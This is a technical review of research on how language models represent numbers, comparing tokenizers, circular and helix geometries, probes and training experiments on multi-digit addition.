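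The tens digit is partly readable at the equals sign because it helps determine whether the hundreds digit needs a carry. In 347 + 231, the tens add up to 7, so no carry can reach the hundreds whatever the units are. In 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so the units decide whether the answer begins with 3 or 4. Baeumel and colleagues propose that the models look ahead only one digit and guess when the tens add up to 9. The table shows how often each model got the first digit right on 100 problems of each kind.

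| Kind of problem | Example | Mistral | Gemma | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Carry from units to tens only | 236 + 125 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Carry from tens to hundreds | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Tens add up to 9, units carry | 246 + 155 | 77% | 81% | 100% |
| Tens add up to 9, units don't carry | 256 + 142 | 71% | 86% | 100% |

The single-digit models are less accurate exactly where the proposal predicts, but they are still right 71 to 86 percent of the time, well above the 50 percent expected from guessing between carry and no carry.

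The overall accuracy supports the same conclusion once the hard cases are weighted correctly. Baeumel and colleagues calculated that looking ahead one digit should give 97.4 percent accuracy on the first digit, which is close to what they measured. They treated the 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely, but ten of the hundred pairs of digits add up to 9, so a model that guessed in those cases would be right about 95 percent of the time overall. Gemma scored 97.1 percent without an example in the prompt and 98.0 percent with one. Mistral scored 94.6 and 97.5 percent.

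Mistral and Gemma therefore seem to have some information about the units at the equals sign. They need only the carry, meaning whether the units add up to 10 or more, and they can represent that without representing the units digit of the answer. A probe for the units digit would largely miss the carry. A probe trained to predict the carry would better test how far ahead these models compute.

### A circle at the equals sign in Gemma 2

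Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) provide the clearest picture of a circular layout in a model with single-digit tokens. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, they gave Gemma 2 2B three-digit additions and plotted the hidden states at the equals sign along the directions of greatest variation, coloured by the hundreds digit of the correct answer. The digits were mixed together at layer 15 but formed clusters in a roughly circular arrangement at layer 25, one of the last of the model's 26 layers.

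This is stronger evidence of shape than a successful circular probe alone. A circular probe also predicted the first digit of the model's answer with about 92 percent accuracy in the last layers. It used only two directions but did as well as a small neural network. A probe that placed the digits along a straight line failed.

The circle isn't complete, however. Both numbers in each problem are at least 100 and their sum is below 1,000, so the answer's hundreds digit is always between 2 and 9. Without 0 and 1, the data can't show whether the digits form a closed circle or just a curved line. The arrangement also appears late, just before the model chooses the next token, so it may reflect the vectors Gemma uses to predict the ten digit tokens rather than the shape it uses for arithmetic.

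Sun and colleagues also trained small neural networks on layer 5 activations to read the digits of the two numbers being added. The networks' accuracy ranged from 88 to 100 percent, depending on the digit, whereas the answer's first digit became readable only much later. A single-digit model could therefore have one arrangement for the digits of its input and another for those of its answer, and the plots of late layers concern only the answer.

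### Neurons for each digit position

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found in *Modular Arithmetic* that models with either kind of tokenizer have neurons that specialize in one digit position. They tested the models on sums and differences of three-digit numbers without carries. For each neuron in the small networks that follow attention, they measured how well its activity distinguishes between different calculations in one position. For example, a neuron belongs to the units group if it responds similarly to 157 + 431 and 237 + 361, which both have 7 + 1 in the units position, but differently to sums with other units digits.

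To test whether these groups affect the answer, the researchers copied the groups' activity from one problem to another. For example, 347 + 231 is 578, and 261 + 512 is 773. If the model solves the first problem with the units group's activity from the second, its answer should become 573. The table shows how often such a swap changed only the intended digit of the answer in addition problems.

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
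|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |

For Llama 3 8B, these rates are well above the 10 to 15 percent that Levy and Geva achieved by flipping digits. The swap is also a much larger edit, because about 60 percent of the neurons in a layer belong to one of the three groups, and the swap affects about ten layers. It may work better than reversing and magnifying two directions because it replaces the activity with values the model itself produced on a real problem.

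All three models in the table have a 0–999 tokenizer, so they produce the whole answer at once. Gemma 2 9B has one token per digit, and its neuron groups at the equals sign are quite different. The hundreds group includes 70 to 90 percent of the neurons in each layer from layer 28 to the end. The tens group is large from layer 28 to layer 31 and then shrinks sharply, and there is no units group.

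*Modular Arithmetic* nevertheless concludes that such groups exist regardless of the tokenizer. At the equals sign, this is true for the digit Gemma is about to write and, briefly, for the next one, but not for the units digit. The short-lived tens group is consistent with the model checking for a carry. A units group might well exist later, when Gemma has written the 5 and the 7 and has to produce the 8, but the experiment couldn't have found one because it looked only at the first digit of the answer.

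The digit groups are also compatible with most of the helix. In Llama 3, one neuron in the units group responds to whether the answer is even, a pattern with period 2. The helix's circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 depend only on the last digit, so they and the units group can be two descriptions of the same information. The two accounts differ over the period-100 circle and the line, which depend on more than one digit.

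### No helix fit so far

A search of the literature found no study that fits a helix to the hidden states of Llama 2, Mistral, Gemma or Qwen, or uses Fourier analysis to examine how these models represent numbers written in digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted helices only to models in which every number from 0 to 99 is a single token. It is therefore an open question whether a model with one token per digit forms a helix at a number's last digit.

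In perhaps the closest experiment, from *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) showed six models a row of identical items and asked how many there were. The models included Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, from families that have used single-digit tokenizers. At the final token of the prompt, Dai and Fan looked for waves with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20 in the count. Near the end of the network, they could read a period-10 wave in every model, but only two models had a clearer wave than a smooth representation of the count's size would produce.

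They also rotated this period-10 pattern by the angles corresponding to one to nine extra items. If the model used the pattern as a circle, the last digit of the answer should have changed to match. The answer changed in at most 6 of 180 prompts per model, and never to the matching digit. This is evidence against the models using such a circle at that point, but it does not test how a single-digit model represents a written number such as 347. The counting prompts contain no written number, and a single-digit model writes the last digit of a two-digit count only after the first.

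Fourier patterns can occur with digit tokens. In a model trained only to multiply, *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) found the ten digits at the corners of a pentagonal prism, the shape that periods of 5 and 2 produce together. This result covers only single digits, so it doesn't show how a model combines three of them.

A full test could use the hidden states at the last digit of the 900 numbers from 100 to 999. Each number has three tokens, which avoids the distortions at 10 and 100, and 900 is a multiple of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100.

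The usual spikes would mean little in such a test. The last token of 347 is a 7, as it is for 357 and 367, so the embedding of that 7 can produce spikes at periods 10, 5 and 2, and the matching separability, before any layer has processed it. In Mistral, this result would therefore show only that the tokenizer had put the 7 last, whereas in Llama 3 it would show that the model had learned something about 347.

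A period of 100 would be more informative, provided that the numbers within each decade spread out along the circle instead of clustering by tens digit. A kappa above 86.5 percent for period 3 would also be more informative. Digits stored separately can't exceed that limit, so a higher score in Mistral or Gemma would show that the model had combined the digits.

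## Numbers longer than one token

A large number vocabulary lets a model avoid combining digits only when numbers are short. Llama 3 has no embedding for 1234 and GPT-2 has none for 2249, so both models have to assemble these numbers in the hidden state at the last token, as models with single-digit tokens do. Their tokens are harder to combine than single digits because they can be one, two or three digits long.

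### The place value of a chunk

Under Llama 3's left-to-right chunking, if the last chunk $b$ has $k$ digits and $a$ is the number formed by the digits before it, the whole number is

$$n = 10^k a + b.$$

The factor $10^k$ also determines how far a change in the first token moves the number around a circle. The last two columns of the table show this movement for circles of period 100 and 1,000 when the first token changes from 123 to 124.

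| Number | Tokens | Value of the 123 | Period-100 circle | Period-1,000 circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1234 | 123 · 4 | 1,230 | 36° | 3.6° |
| 12345 | 123 · 45 | 12,300 | 0° | 36° |
| 123456 | 123 · 456 | 123,000 | 0° | 0° |

The hidden state at the token 123 is the same in all three cases. If the model builds either circle at the last token, it has to rotate the first token's contribution by an amount that depends on the last token's length, which is available at that position. A token of one or two digits also marks the end of the number, whereas another token may follow 456.

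Dietz and Klakow built a calculator module that reads digits from Llama 3.1's hidden states after the first layer. When they gave the units digit a fixed slot, training often failed to converge. Giving the leading digit a fixed slot instead solved the problem, because the fourth digit from the left is always in the second token, however long the number is. Since the module reads from such an early layer, this result provides little evidence about whether later layers compute the place values.

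### Chunking from the right

Chunking from the right splits 1234567 into 1, 234 and 567. Every number above 999 is then $n = 1000a + b$, where $b$ is the last chunk and $a$ is the number formed by the chunks before it. *Right to Left Integer Tokenization* (2024), a blog post, gives the usual reason to expect better arithmetic from this, which is that written addition also starts at the right.

Singh and Strouse tested this idea in early 2024 on OpenAI models from March 2023, using commas to force the digits into groups counted from the right. On additions with numbers of seven to nine digits, accuracy rose from 75.6 to 97.8 percent for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4 to 98.9 percent for GPT-4. Other separators, such as # and $, worked about as well as commas. Separators that grouped the digits from the left did not help, so the gain didn't come from the extra tokens.

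Most of GPT-3.5's errors occurred when the answer had more digits than either of the numbers being added. Accuracy on these problems was 8.25 percent. Every wrong answer of the right length had the first three digits correct and the fourth wrong. The paper's example 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536 suggests why. The tokens are 830 · 208 · 0 and 352 · 945 · 6, and the answer is 118 · 315 · 36. Adding the first tokens, with the carry from the second ones, gives 1183. This doesn't fit in one token, so the 3, which is the answer's fourth digit, has to move into the next token.

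Misaligned chunks alone don't cause the failure. When the answer was as long as one of the two numbers, GPT-3.5 made only 56 errors in 900 problems, even though the two numbers had different lengths and misaligned chunks in two thirds of the problems. It could evidently handle some differences in place value. The gap between the two directions was smaller in GPT-4 and widened again in GPT-4 Turbo.

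Adding commas to a number changes how an existing model processes it, but doesn't reveal what the model would have learned with another tokenizer. Hugging Face's *From Digits to Decisions* compared models trained on the same data with different number tokenizers, adjusting the number of layers to keep parameter counts similar. It reports that chunking from the right matched or beat chunking from the left on all tasks, and that single-digit tokenization did best when the results were split by operation. Changing how a finished model tokenizes numbers may help less. At ICML 2026, *Are Non-BPE Tokenizers Ready to Improve LLM Numeracy?* reported that controlled digit chunking, added through distillation, did not improve on standard byte pair encoding when general language ability was also taken into account.

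Developers still disagree about which direction to group digits in. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that groups digits from the right, and cites Singh and Strouse as the reason. *Motif 3* (2026), published six months later, describes a pattern that takes up to three digits at a time from the left. If a model's documentation mentions only "three-digit groups", readers therefore can't tell whether 12345 splits into 12 and 345 or into 123 and 45.

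The Arcee report describes each three-digit token in its scheme as having a fixed place value, which is true only when counting from the end of the number. A language model reads from the front, so when it reaches the 123 in 123456789, the text so far doesn't show whether the token stands for thousands or millions. Dutulescu and colleagues describe one remedy from earlier work by Schwartz and colleagues, which is to write the number of digits in front of the number. *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026) proposes marking each three-digit group with its magnitude instead.

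All of these comparisons measured accuracy rather than geometry. The geometry should differ mainly at the last token. If digits are chunked from the right, 12347 ends in the token 347, whose embedding may already represent the hundreds digit on a circle. If they are chunked from the left, it ends in 47, and the model has to get the hundreds digit, 3, from the previous token, 123.

### Remainders of numbers up to 999,999

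Fu and colleagues tested whether remainders stay readable in longer numbers. They gave seven pretrained models numbers up to 999,999 and trained linear classifiers on a middle layer's hidden state at the last token. They call this a harder test than the test on embeddings because the last token alone does not determine the number, so the model has to carry information from one token to the next.

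The table shows their kappa scores in percent. The bottom two rows are calculated and give the best possible scores for a classifier that sees only the last token under Llama 3's chunking.

| | Period 10 | Period 100 | Period 1,000 | Period 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 98.1 | −1.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.0 | −1.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 98.1 | 96.3 | 88.4 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99.1 | 98.4 | 92.1 | −0.2 |
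| Llama-3-8B | 99.1 | 98.5 | 92.1 | −0.5 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 2.7 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.7 | −0.4 |
| *Last token only, all numbers equally likely* | 100 | 99.2 | 91.0 | about 0 |
| *Last token only, equal shares of 4, 5 and 6 digits* | 100 | 69.7 | 36.9 | about 0 |

Scores at periods 2 and 5 are at least 97.7 for every model. But periods 2, 5 and 10 can't show that a model combines tokens, whatever its tokenizer, because the last token of a number always contains its last digit. The test is also easier than the one on embeddings, where the classifier had never seen the embeddings of the test numbers. Here, the classifier may train on 789456 and then be tested on 123456, which ends in the same token, 456. It can succeed by recognising that token, even if the numbers have no regular arrangement.

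For Llama 3, the same objection applies to most of the results at periods 100 and 1,000. A six-digit number splits into two three-digit tokens, and the second token is the number's remainder on division by 1,000. Six-digit numbers make up 90 percent of the range. A classifier that ignores the first token gets all of them right, along with roughly a tenth of the five-digit numbers and a hundredth of the four-digit numbers. This gives it a kappa of 91.0, compared with 92.1 for Llama-3-8B.

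How much this matters depends on how Fu and colleagues chose the numbers, which they don't report. If they drew them uniformly from the range, the last token alone would be enough to reach about the same scores as Llama's. If they drew equal shares of each length, the last token alone could reach only 36.9, and a score of 92.1 would be strong evidence that Llama combines its tokens. They may have done the latter, since they balanced the lengths when they generated nine-digit addition problems for another experiment. However, the Llama scores are close to the uniform row at all three periods, which makes uniform sampling more likely but doesn't establish it.

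Separate scores for each number length would settle the question. 12345 leaves a remainder of 345 when divided by 1,000, and the 3 is in the first token, so a classifier restricted to five-digit numbers can't do well from the last token alone. For six-digit numbers, a period of 10,000 would be a good test, because 123456 leaves a remainder of 3456, and its first 3 is also in the first token. Fu and colleagues write that separability extends to this period, but their results table stops at 1,000.

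### Remainders that need both tokens

Period 7 does require both tokens. Since 1,001 is a multiple of 7, the number 1,000 leaves the same remainder as −1, and for a six-digit number

$$n = 1000a + b \equiv b - a \pmod 7.$$

For 123456, this gives 456 − 123 = 333, and both 123456 and 333 leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 7. The last token alone gives practically no information about the remainder of the whole number, because the first token is about equally likely to have any remainder. Under Llama 3's chunking, the rule becomes $2a + b$ for five-digit numbers and $3a + b$ for four-digit numbers, where $a$ is the value of the first token and $b$ is the value of the second.

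Every model is near chance at period 7, but these models also do badly at period 7 on single-token numbers. If the remainder of 456 modulo 7 is hard to read from its embedding, there is little reason to expect the remainder of 123456 to be readable. The near-chance results therefore don't show that the models represent a number's tokens separately.

Period 3 would be a fairer test. The numbers 10, 100 and 1,000 all leave a remainder of 1 on division by 3, so $n \equiv a + b \pmod 3$ for every length, and the last token alone again doesn't help predict the remainder. Llama-3-8B's embeddings have a kappa of 99.8 at this period, so they already encode each chunk's remainder. Any score well above chance would show that information from the first token had reached the last position. A score above about 83 percent would also show that the model had combined the two chunks, because a linear classifier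 can't exceed that if the hidden state merely stores them side by side. Separately stored digits are limited to 86.5 percent for the same reason. Fu and colleagues did not include period 3 in their test of longer numbers.

### What GPT-2's irregular splits add

The last token of a number varies much more in GPT-2. According to *bpe blues +*, 95.7 percent of four-digit numbers after a space have two tokens, 2.4 percent have three and the rest have one. The number 3500 splits into 35 and 00, 4500 into 4 and 500, and 4761 into 4, 76 and 1. A short token can come first, in the middle or last, so it doesn't mark the end of a number.

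This irregularity makes GPT-2's score at period 1,000 better evidence than Llama's. GPT-2 lacks tokens for 181 three-digit numbers, though it has one for every smaller number. A longer number that ends in one of these 181 strings normally has a last token of one or two digits. There are only 110 such tokens, counting those with leading zeros, and a classifier given only the last token must give the same answer for every number that ends in that token. It can get at most 110 of the 181 endings right. Numbers with the other 71 endings make up 7.1 percent of all numbers, so kappa could not exceed about 93 percent. Longer tokens, such as those for years, could raise this limit by about a point.

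GPT-2 scores 98.1 and GPT-2 XL scores 99.0, so both must be using digits from earlier tokens. This holds whether the sample was uniform or balanced by length, because the last three digits are evenly spread in both cases. The same calculation can't show whether Mamba-2.8B uses earlier digits, because its vocabulary has fewer gaps.

The difference between the models more likely comes from the classifier, because it would be odd if GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, could combine tokens and Llama-3-8B could not. If the last token is enough to determine the answer for nine tenths of the training numbers, the classifier can do well without learning where the hidden state stores the previous token's digits. With GPT-2, the last token is often not enough, so the classifier has to learn this.

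### Reading earlier chunks from the last token

Štefánik and colleagues trained sinusoidal probes to identify each of a number's earlier tokens from the hidden state at the last token alone. They took BBC news texts from after the models' release or training cutoff and replaced the numbers in them with numbers two to six tokens long.

In Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest Llama 3 model, the probe recovered the second-to-last token with 99 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell quickly for numbers longer than three tokens (a billion or more) and was close to zero for the fifth token back. Llama-3.2-1B has the lowest score of the seven models at period 1,000 despite the probe's success on the second-to-last token, so that score doesn't reliably indicate what the model's hidden states contain.

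Štefánik and colleagues compared their probe with TunedLens, a general tool that translates a hidden state into the prediction the model would eventually make from it. TunedLens recovered number tokens only up to two steps back, with only about 50 percent accuracy. It sometimes recovered other tokens up to five steps back, so a researcher relying on it would conclude that models retain earlier words better than earlier digits. The sinusoidal probe shows that this conclusion is wrong for the nearest chunks. TunedLens learns to reproduce the model's output, but a hidden state can contain an earlier chunk that the model is not about to predict.

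The 99 percent figure concerns the identity of the chunk, not its place value. The correct answer for the first token is 123 in 1234, 12345 and 123456, and a model could allow this answer to be recovered by using attention to copy the token to the last position. The hidden state would then hold two numbers below 1,000, each with its own waves, but not necessarily a single shape for the whole number. One way to test whether the model has also worked out the place value is to probe for the thousands digit, which is the 1 of the first token in 1234, the 2 in 12345 and the 3 in 123456. Training the probe on two of these lengths and testing it on the third would show whether the model represents the thousands digit the same way wherever the tokenizer puts it.

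## Training on addition with different tokenizers

Finished models differ in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate the tokenizer's effect. A cleaner test is to train the same model several times, changing only how the tokenizer splits numbers. Two 2026 studies came close to this with addition problems. Fu and colleagues trained models only on sums, and Hong and colleagues mixed sums into web text.

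### Sums in one token and in several

Fu and colleagues trained transformers with about 300 million parameters from random starting weights on problems such as 347 + 231 = 578. They computed the training loss only on the answer. They trained each model on 3 billion tokens and used two random seeds for each optimizer, Muon and AdamW. In one version of the task, the numbers had up to nine digits, so Llama 3's tokenizer split the longer ones into two or three tokens. In the other version, both numbers and their sum were below 1,000, so each was a single token.

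| | Up to nine digits | Up to three digits |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per number | 1 to 3 | 1 |
| Possible problems | about 10¹⁸ | about 500,000 |
| Fourier spikes | same periods with both optimizers | vary with optimizer and seed |
| Kappa at periods 2, 5 and 10 | near-perfect | near chance |
| Circular probe for the last digit | 84% | 11% |

All these measurements are of the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999, which both versions share. Chance accuracy for the circular probe is 10 percent. The probe's success on the nine-digit model shows that two directions are enough to recover most last digits, but it doesn't prove that the embeddings lie on a circle.

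In the single-token runs with Muon, the embeddings had spikes, but not at the periods of interest. With AdamW, one seed memorised the training problems and then, after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens, quickly learned to solve new ones, a delayed jump called grokking. The other AdamW seed never got all of its training problems right and stayed at chance on new ones. The table therefore partly compares models that learned to add with models that did not. The AdamW run that learned is the most informative. If its kappa was also near chance, a model can add three-digit numbers without separable last digits in its embeddings.

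### Why splitting the answer favours circles

Fu and colleagues explain the difference by what the model has to write. Take 347658 + 231914 = 579572, which the tokenizer splits into 347 · 658, 231 · 914 and 579 · 572. The last tokens add up to 1,572, so the model has to write 572 and carry 1. The first tokens and the carry then add up to 579. Counting chunks from the right, starting at 0, each chunk of the answer is

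$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \gamma_i) \bmod 1000,$$

where the carry $\gamma_i$ is 0 or 1, and $\gamma_0 = 0$. When the whole sum fits in one token, the total never passes 999 and nothing wraps around. The same training problems would be equally correct as addition modulo 1,111.

Circles suit sums that wrap around, for a reason that Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, state as a lemma. Write a number's position on a circle of period $T$ as the complex number $z(n) = e^{2\pi i n/T}$. Then

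$$z(a)\, z(b) = z(a+b),$$

so adding two numbers means adding their angles. On a circle of period 10, 1,572 and 572 are at the same point, because 1,000 is exactly a hundred turns. The model can drop the thousand without correcting anything. On a circle of period 7, 1,000 is 142 and six sevenths turns, so the model would have to correct the angle whenever it carries.

In single-token addition there is nothing to drop, so every period works equally well. This fits the Muon runs, whose spikes appeared at unexpected periods. It also means these models may still have learned circles, since a kappa near chance rules out a clear circle only at the tested periods, not at others such as 6.3.

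This pressure acts directly on the embeddings because the models use the same table to read and write tokens. Fu and colleagues argue that it raises $\Phi_{1000}$, the total power at the frequencies 1/1000, 2/1000 and so on, and hence the power at every period that divides 1,000, but the second claim doesn't follow from the first. With 1,000 embeddings, $\Phi_{1000}$ includes every frequency except zero, so it is high whenever the embeddings differ from one another, even if they have no power at period 10. Wrapping at 1,000 doesn't single out the periods 2, 5 and 10 either, because a wave that makes 143 turns per thousand numbers, with a period of about 6.99, also returns to its starting point after 1,000.

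The missing reason may be how Llama 3's tokenizer splits numbers. It groups digits in threes from the left, so the last token of an answer can have one, two or three digits, and it equals the sum modulo 10, 100 or 1,000 accordingly. The formula above assumes that all the chunks line up in threes. If Fu and colleagues chose the lengths of the two numbers independently and didn't pad them with zeros, both lengths are multiples of three in only one problem in nine. But the last digit of the answer always depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, which are always at the end of their last tokens. Circles that repeat every ten numbers therefore help in every problem, while a wave of period 6.99 helps only when the chunks line up. Training on numbers padded to nine digits would test this, because all the chunks would then line up and the advantage of periods 2, 5 and 10 should shrink.

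### Six-digit numbers with two tokenizers

The nine-digit and three-digit tasks differ in the number of possible problems as well as the number of tokens. A model that trains on 3 billion tokens of three-digit sums goes through the half million possible problems about a thousand times, so it can memorise them. To vary the tokenizer alone, Fu and colleagues trained two models on six-digit addition. One tokenizer split numbers into three-digit chunks, and the other had single tokens for most numbers of up to six digits. Only the model with three-digit chunks developed the spikes and the separable remainders at periods 2, 5 and 10.

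Memorisation can't easily explain this result, because there are far too many six-digit problems to repeat in training. But the six-digit tokenizer needs up to a million number tokens, compared with a thousand for the three-digit tokenizer. With the same amount of training data, each token would appear roughly a thousand times less often. At the width of the other models, the embeddings for these tokens would also take about a billion parameters, five times as many as all the layers together. A model could fail to organise these embeddings simply because each token rarely appears in the training data.

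The three-digit task has a small vocabulary but few problems, while the six-digit task has many problems but an enormous vocabulary. Since the single-token model failed to develop the usual geometry on both, the single token is the simplest common explanation. A better test would be single-token addition modulo 1,000, where 658 + 914 = 572. This would keep the small vocabulary and the single-token answer but add the wraparound. If Fu and colleagues are right, the model should develop circles whose periods divide 1,000 evenly.

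### Bases 15 and 16

If addition creates the periods, they should change with the base used to write the numbers. Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit sums in bases 10, 15 and 16. Classifiers achieved perfect separation at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the base-10 model, and at periods 3, 5 and 15 in the base-15 model. This is strong evidence that the periods come from the notation, since nothing in these models' training data favours multiples of ten. The base-16 model had spikes at arbitrary frequencies, and the classifiers did no better than chance.

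Fu and colleagues attribute the failure in base 16 to the Chinese remainder theorem. Since 10 is 2 × 5, and 2 and 5 have no common factor, a model can find the last digit of a sum from the sum's remainders on division by 2 and by 5. For example, 7 + 8 is odd because one number is odd and the other is even. It is also divisible by 5, because 7 and 8 leave remainders of 2 and 3, which add up to 5. The only odd digit divisible by 5 is 5, so the sum ends in 5. The same method works in base 15, since 15 is 3 × 5. But 16 is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, and the remainders on division by its smaller factors don't determine the remainder on division by 16.

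This may explain why a base-16 model gains less from learning small periods, but it doesn't explain why it learns none of them. The argument about chunks also applies to base 16, because each chunk of the answer wraps around at a power of 16, which is divisible by 2, 4, 8 and 16. The last base-16 digit also determines whether the number is even. Coprime factors aren't necessary for circles either, because earlier researchers found circles in models trained on addition modulo 113, which is prime. Those circles had arbitrary frequencies, as the base-16 spikes do, so the base-16 model may have learned a similar solution that the classifiers can't detect.

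The base-16 run may also just have trained poorly. Vocabulary size is an unlikely reason, because three-digit chunks would give 4,096 number tokens in base 16 and 3,375 in base 15, where training worked. Runs in base 8 and base 9 would help test whether the coprime factors matter. Both bases are powers of a single prime, so both runs should fail if the factors do matter.

### A check with more seeds

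Two seeds per optimizer are too few to show how often single-token addition leads to a given geometry. In their study of output supervision, Baeumel and colleagues trained 720 much smaller models on three-digit addition. They used ten seeds and 18 combinations of learning rate and weight decay for each tokenization. They varied the tokens of the question and the answer separately, and wrote digits in reverse order so that the units digit came first. They applied circular probes for the answer's digits to the hidden state at the equals sign in the five best checkpoints of each kind.

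| Question | Answer | Accuracy | Digits that circular probes recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit tokens | Digit tokens | 100% | units |
| Digit tokens | One token | 98.9% | all three |
| One token per number | Digit tokens | 98.6% | units |
| One token per number | One token | 85.3% | none |

The last row supports Fu and colleagues. Even the best models with single tokens throughout mostly solved the task without digit circles. Ordinary linear probes still recovered all three digits by the last layer, though the units digit less well, so Baeumel and colleagues conclude that these models encode the digits in some other shape.

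The results also weaken the objection about repeated problems, because they show that a small set of problems doesn't prevent circles by itself. With every tokenizer, the models were trained on each of the half million problems about a hundred times on average, and the ones with digit tokens still learned to add perfectly and had a circle for the units digit.

The second row is harder to reconcile with the mod-1000 explanation. Its answers are single tokens that never wrap around, yet circular probes recover all three digits. Splitting the question into digits seems to be enough to produce circular representations, perhaps because the model then adds digit by digit, and each digit of the answer wraps around at 10. Tokenization would then determine the geometry through the steps of the calculation as well as the tokens of the answer. The comparison isn't exact, because Baeumel and colleagues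 probed hidden states for the answer and Fu and colleagues probed embeddings.

The text-trained models in Fu and colleagues' study learn periods 2, 5 and 10 better than 3, 7 and 9. Decimal patterns in the text, such as the words and other numbers that accompany particular last digits, are a more likely cause than the tokenizer, which is Fu and colleagues' explanation. The single-token addition runs used the same Llama 3 tokenizer and showed no such preference, and web text seldom requires a model to add long numbers. The addition runs are therefore weaker evidence about text-trained models than Fu and colleagues suggest, but they do show that how a tokenizer splits numbers can determine the geometry when a model trains only on addition.

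### A loss that pulls numbers towards a helix

Hong and colleagues added a training loss that imposes a particular shape on the model's number representations, rather than letting the model learn its own, and measured how much faster the model learned to add. The loss should make little difference if the tokenizer already provides the same benefit as the shape.

The loss compares the model's arrangement of the numbers with a target arrangement:

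1. Collect the hidden states of the numbers from 0 to 999 at one layer, as the rows of a matrix $H$.
2. Put the helix coordinates of the same numbers in the rows of a matrix $F$.
3. Subtract the average row from each matrix and take the dot product of every pair of rows. This gives two tables of similarities between numbers, $K_H$ and $K_F$.
4. Compare the tables with linear CKA (centred kernel alignment), which multiplies matching entries, adds up the products and divides by the sizes of the tables:

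$$\mathrm{CKA}(H,F) = \frac{\langle K_H, K_F\rangle}{\lVert K_H\rVert\,\lVert K_F\rVert}.$$

The result is 1 if the two arrangements have the same shape, whatever their position, rotation or overall size. The full training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{L \in S}\bigl(1 - \mathrm{CKA}(H_L, F)\bigr),$$

where $S$ is the set of layers on which the extra term acts and $\lambda$ is its weight.

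In their fine-tuning experiments, Hong and colleagues first tried a simpler loss, which fitted a linear map from the hidden states to the helix. It had no useful effect, because a linear map can take 90 points in 4,096 dimensions to any target, even a shuffled one. CKA doesn't allow arbitrary linear maps, so the hidden states themselves have to take the shape of the helix.

The experiments used small models with OLMo 2's 0–999 tokenizer, trained on 300 million tokens of web text from FineWeb-Edu with addition problems mixed in. The helix loss was active from 5 to 40 percent of the way through training. When sums made up 2 percent of the tokens, the loss raised a 53-million-parameter model's average accuracy over training on new problems from 18.4 to 69.9 percent. A helix with the numbers in shuffled order did not improve accuracy.

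They also tested which part of the helix matters by fine-tuning early checkpoints of OLMo 2 on two-digit sums. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, compared with fine-tuning without an extra loss.

| Target | 1B model, 42 billion tokens | 7B model, 42 billion tokens | 7B model, 84 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full helix | +29.5 | +10.8 | +9.9 |
| Separable remainders, no set shape | +7.3 | +4.1 | +4.2 |
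| Digit code with a single 1 per group | +10.0 | +3.6 | +2.8 |
| Line and period-100 circle only | −1.5 | −3.5 | −3.7 |
| Spikes without separability | −2.4 | −5.4 | −7.7 |

The distinction between spikes and separability therefore matters for addition. Forcing a model to have spikes without separable remainders does not help it add. Separable remainders help even without a prescribed shape, but less than half as much as the helix does, so the regular arrangement of the numbers matters too.

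### Digit tokens compared with the helix loss

Hong and colleagues then replaced whole-number tokens with digit tokens and left all other tokens unchanged. These models had 53 million parameters, and sums of two-digit numbers made up 7 percent of their training tokens. The table shows how much training the models needed to reach 90 percent accuracy on new problems.

| Number tokens | Extra loss | Training tokens needed |
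|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers | none | 205 million |
| Whole numbers | on separate prompts, for part of training | 37 to 41 million |
| Whole numbers | on the numbers in the sums, throughout | 27 million |
| Digits | none | 31 million |
| Digits | on separate prompts | 20 to 33 million |

Digit tokens alone cut the time the model took to reach 90 percent by a factor of 6.6, about as much as the best extra loss did with whole-number tokens. Training with both digit tokens and the loss changed little. Hong and colleagues conclude that the loss gives the model information about place value that digit tokens already provide.

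The exact factor is less certain than the direction because it comes from four seeds at one learning rate, which Hong and colleagues had not tuned for the model without the loss. With sums of numbers up to 999, a better learning rate raised that model's average accuracy from 56 to 66 percent, so a tuned comparison might give a smaller factor. Kreitner and colleagues also found that single-digit tokens consistently beat three-digit tokens in small models trained on web text and a wide range of number tasks.

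Digit tokens also change both how the model reads numbers and how it writes them. Baeumel and colleagues found that using digit tokens in either the input or the output alone was enough to raise the best models' accuracy from 85 to about 99 percent. The gain from digit tokens may therefore come partly from the separate feedback on each digit of the answer. But the loss gives a similar speed-up with whole-number tokens and unchanged answers, which suggests that better number representations account for much of the gain.

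One of the fine-tuning experiments shows how much the way an answer is split into tokens can matter within a single model. Hong and colleagues trained an early checkpoint of OLMo 2 7B on 7,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 999. When a sum is 1,000 or more, its units digit has its own token, so 1234 is split into 123 and 4.

| | Without the helix loss | With the helix loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sums below 1,000 | 0.9% | 6.3% |
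| Sums of 1,000 or more | 0.6% | 51.0% |

Almost all of the gain is on sums whose units digit is a separate token. To write the 4 of 1234, the model only needs the sum modulo 10, which is easy to find on a circle of period 10. Fu and colleagues describe this kind of subproblem. However, a later checkpoint with the helix loss got 28.6 percent of the sums below 1,000 right, even though their units digit is not a separate token.

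### Helix or digit circles

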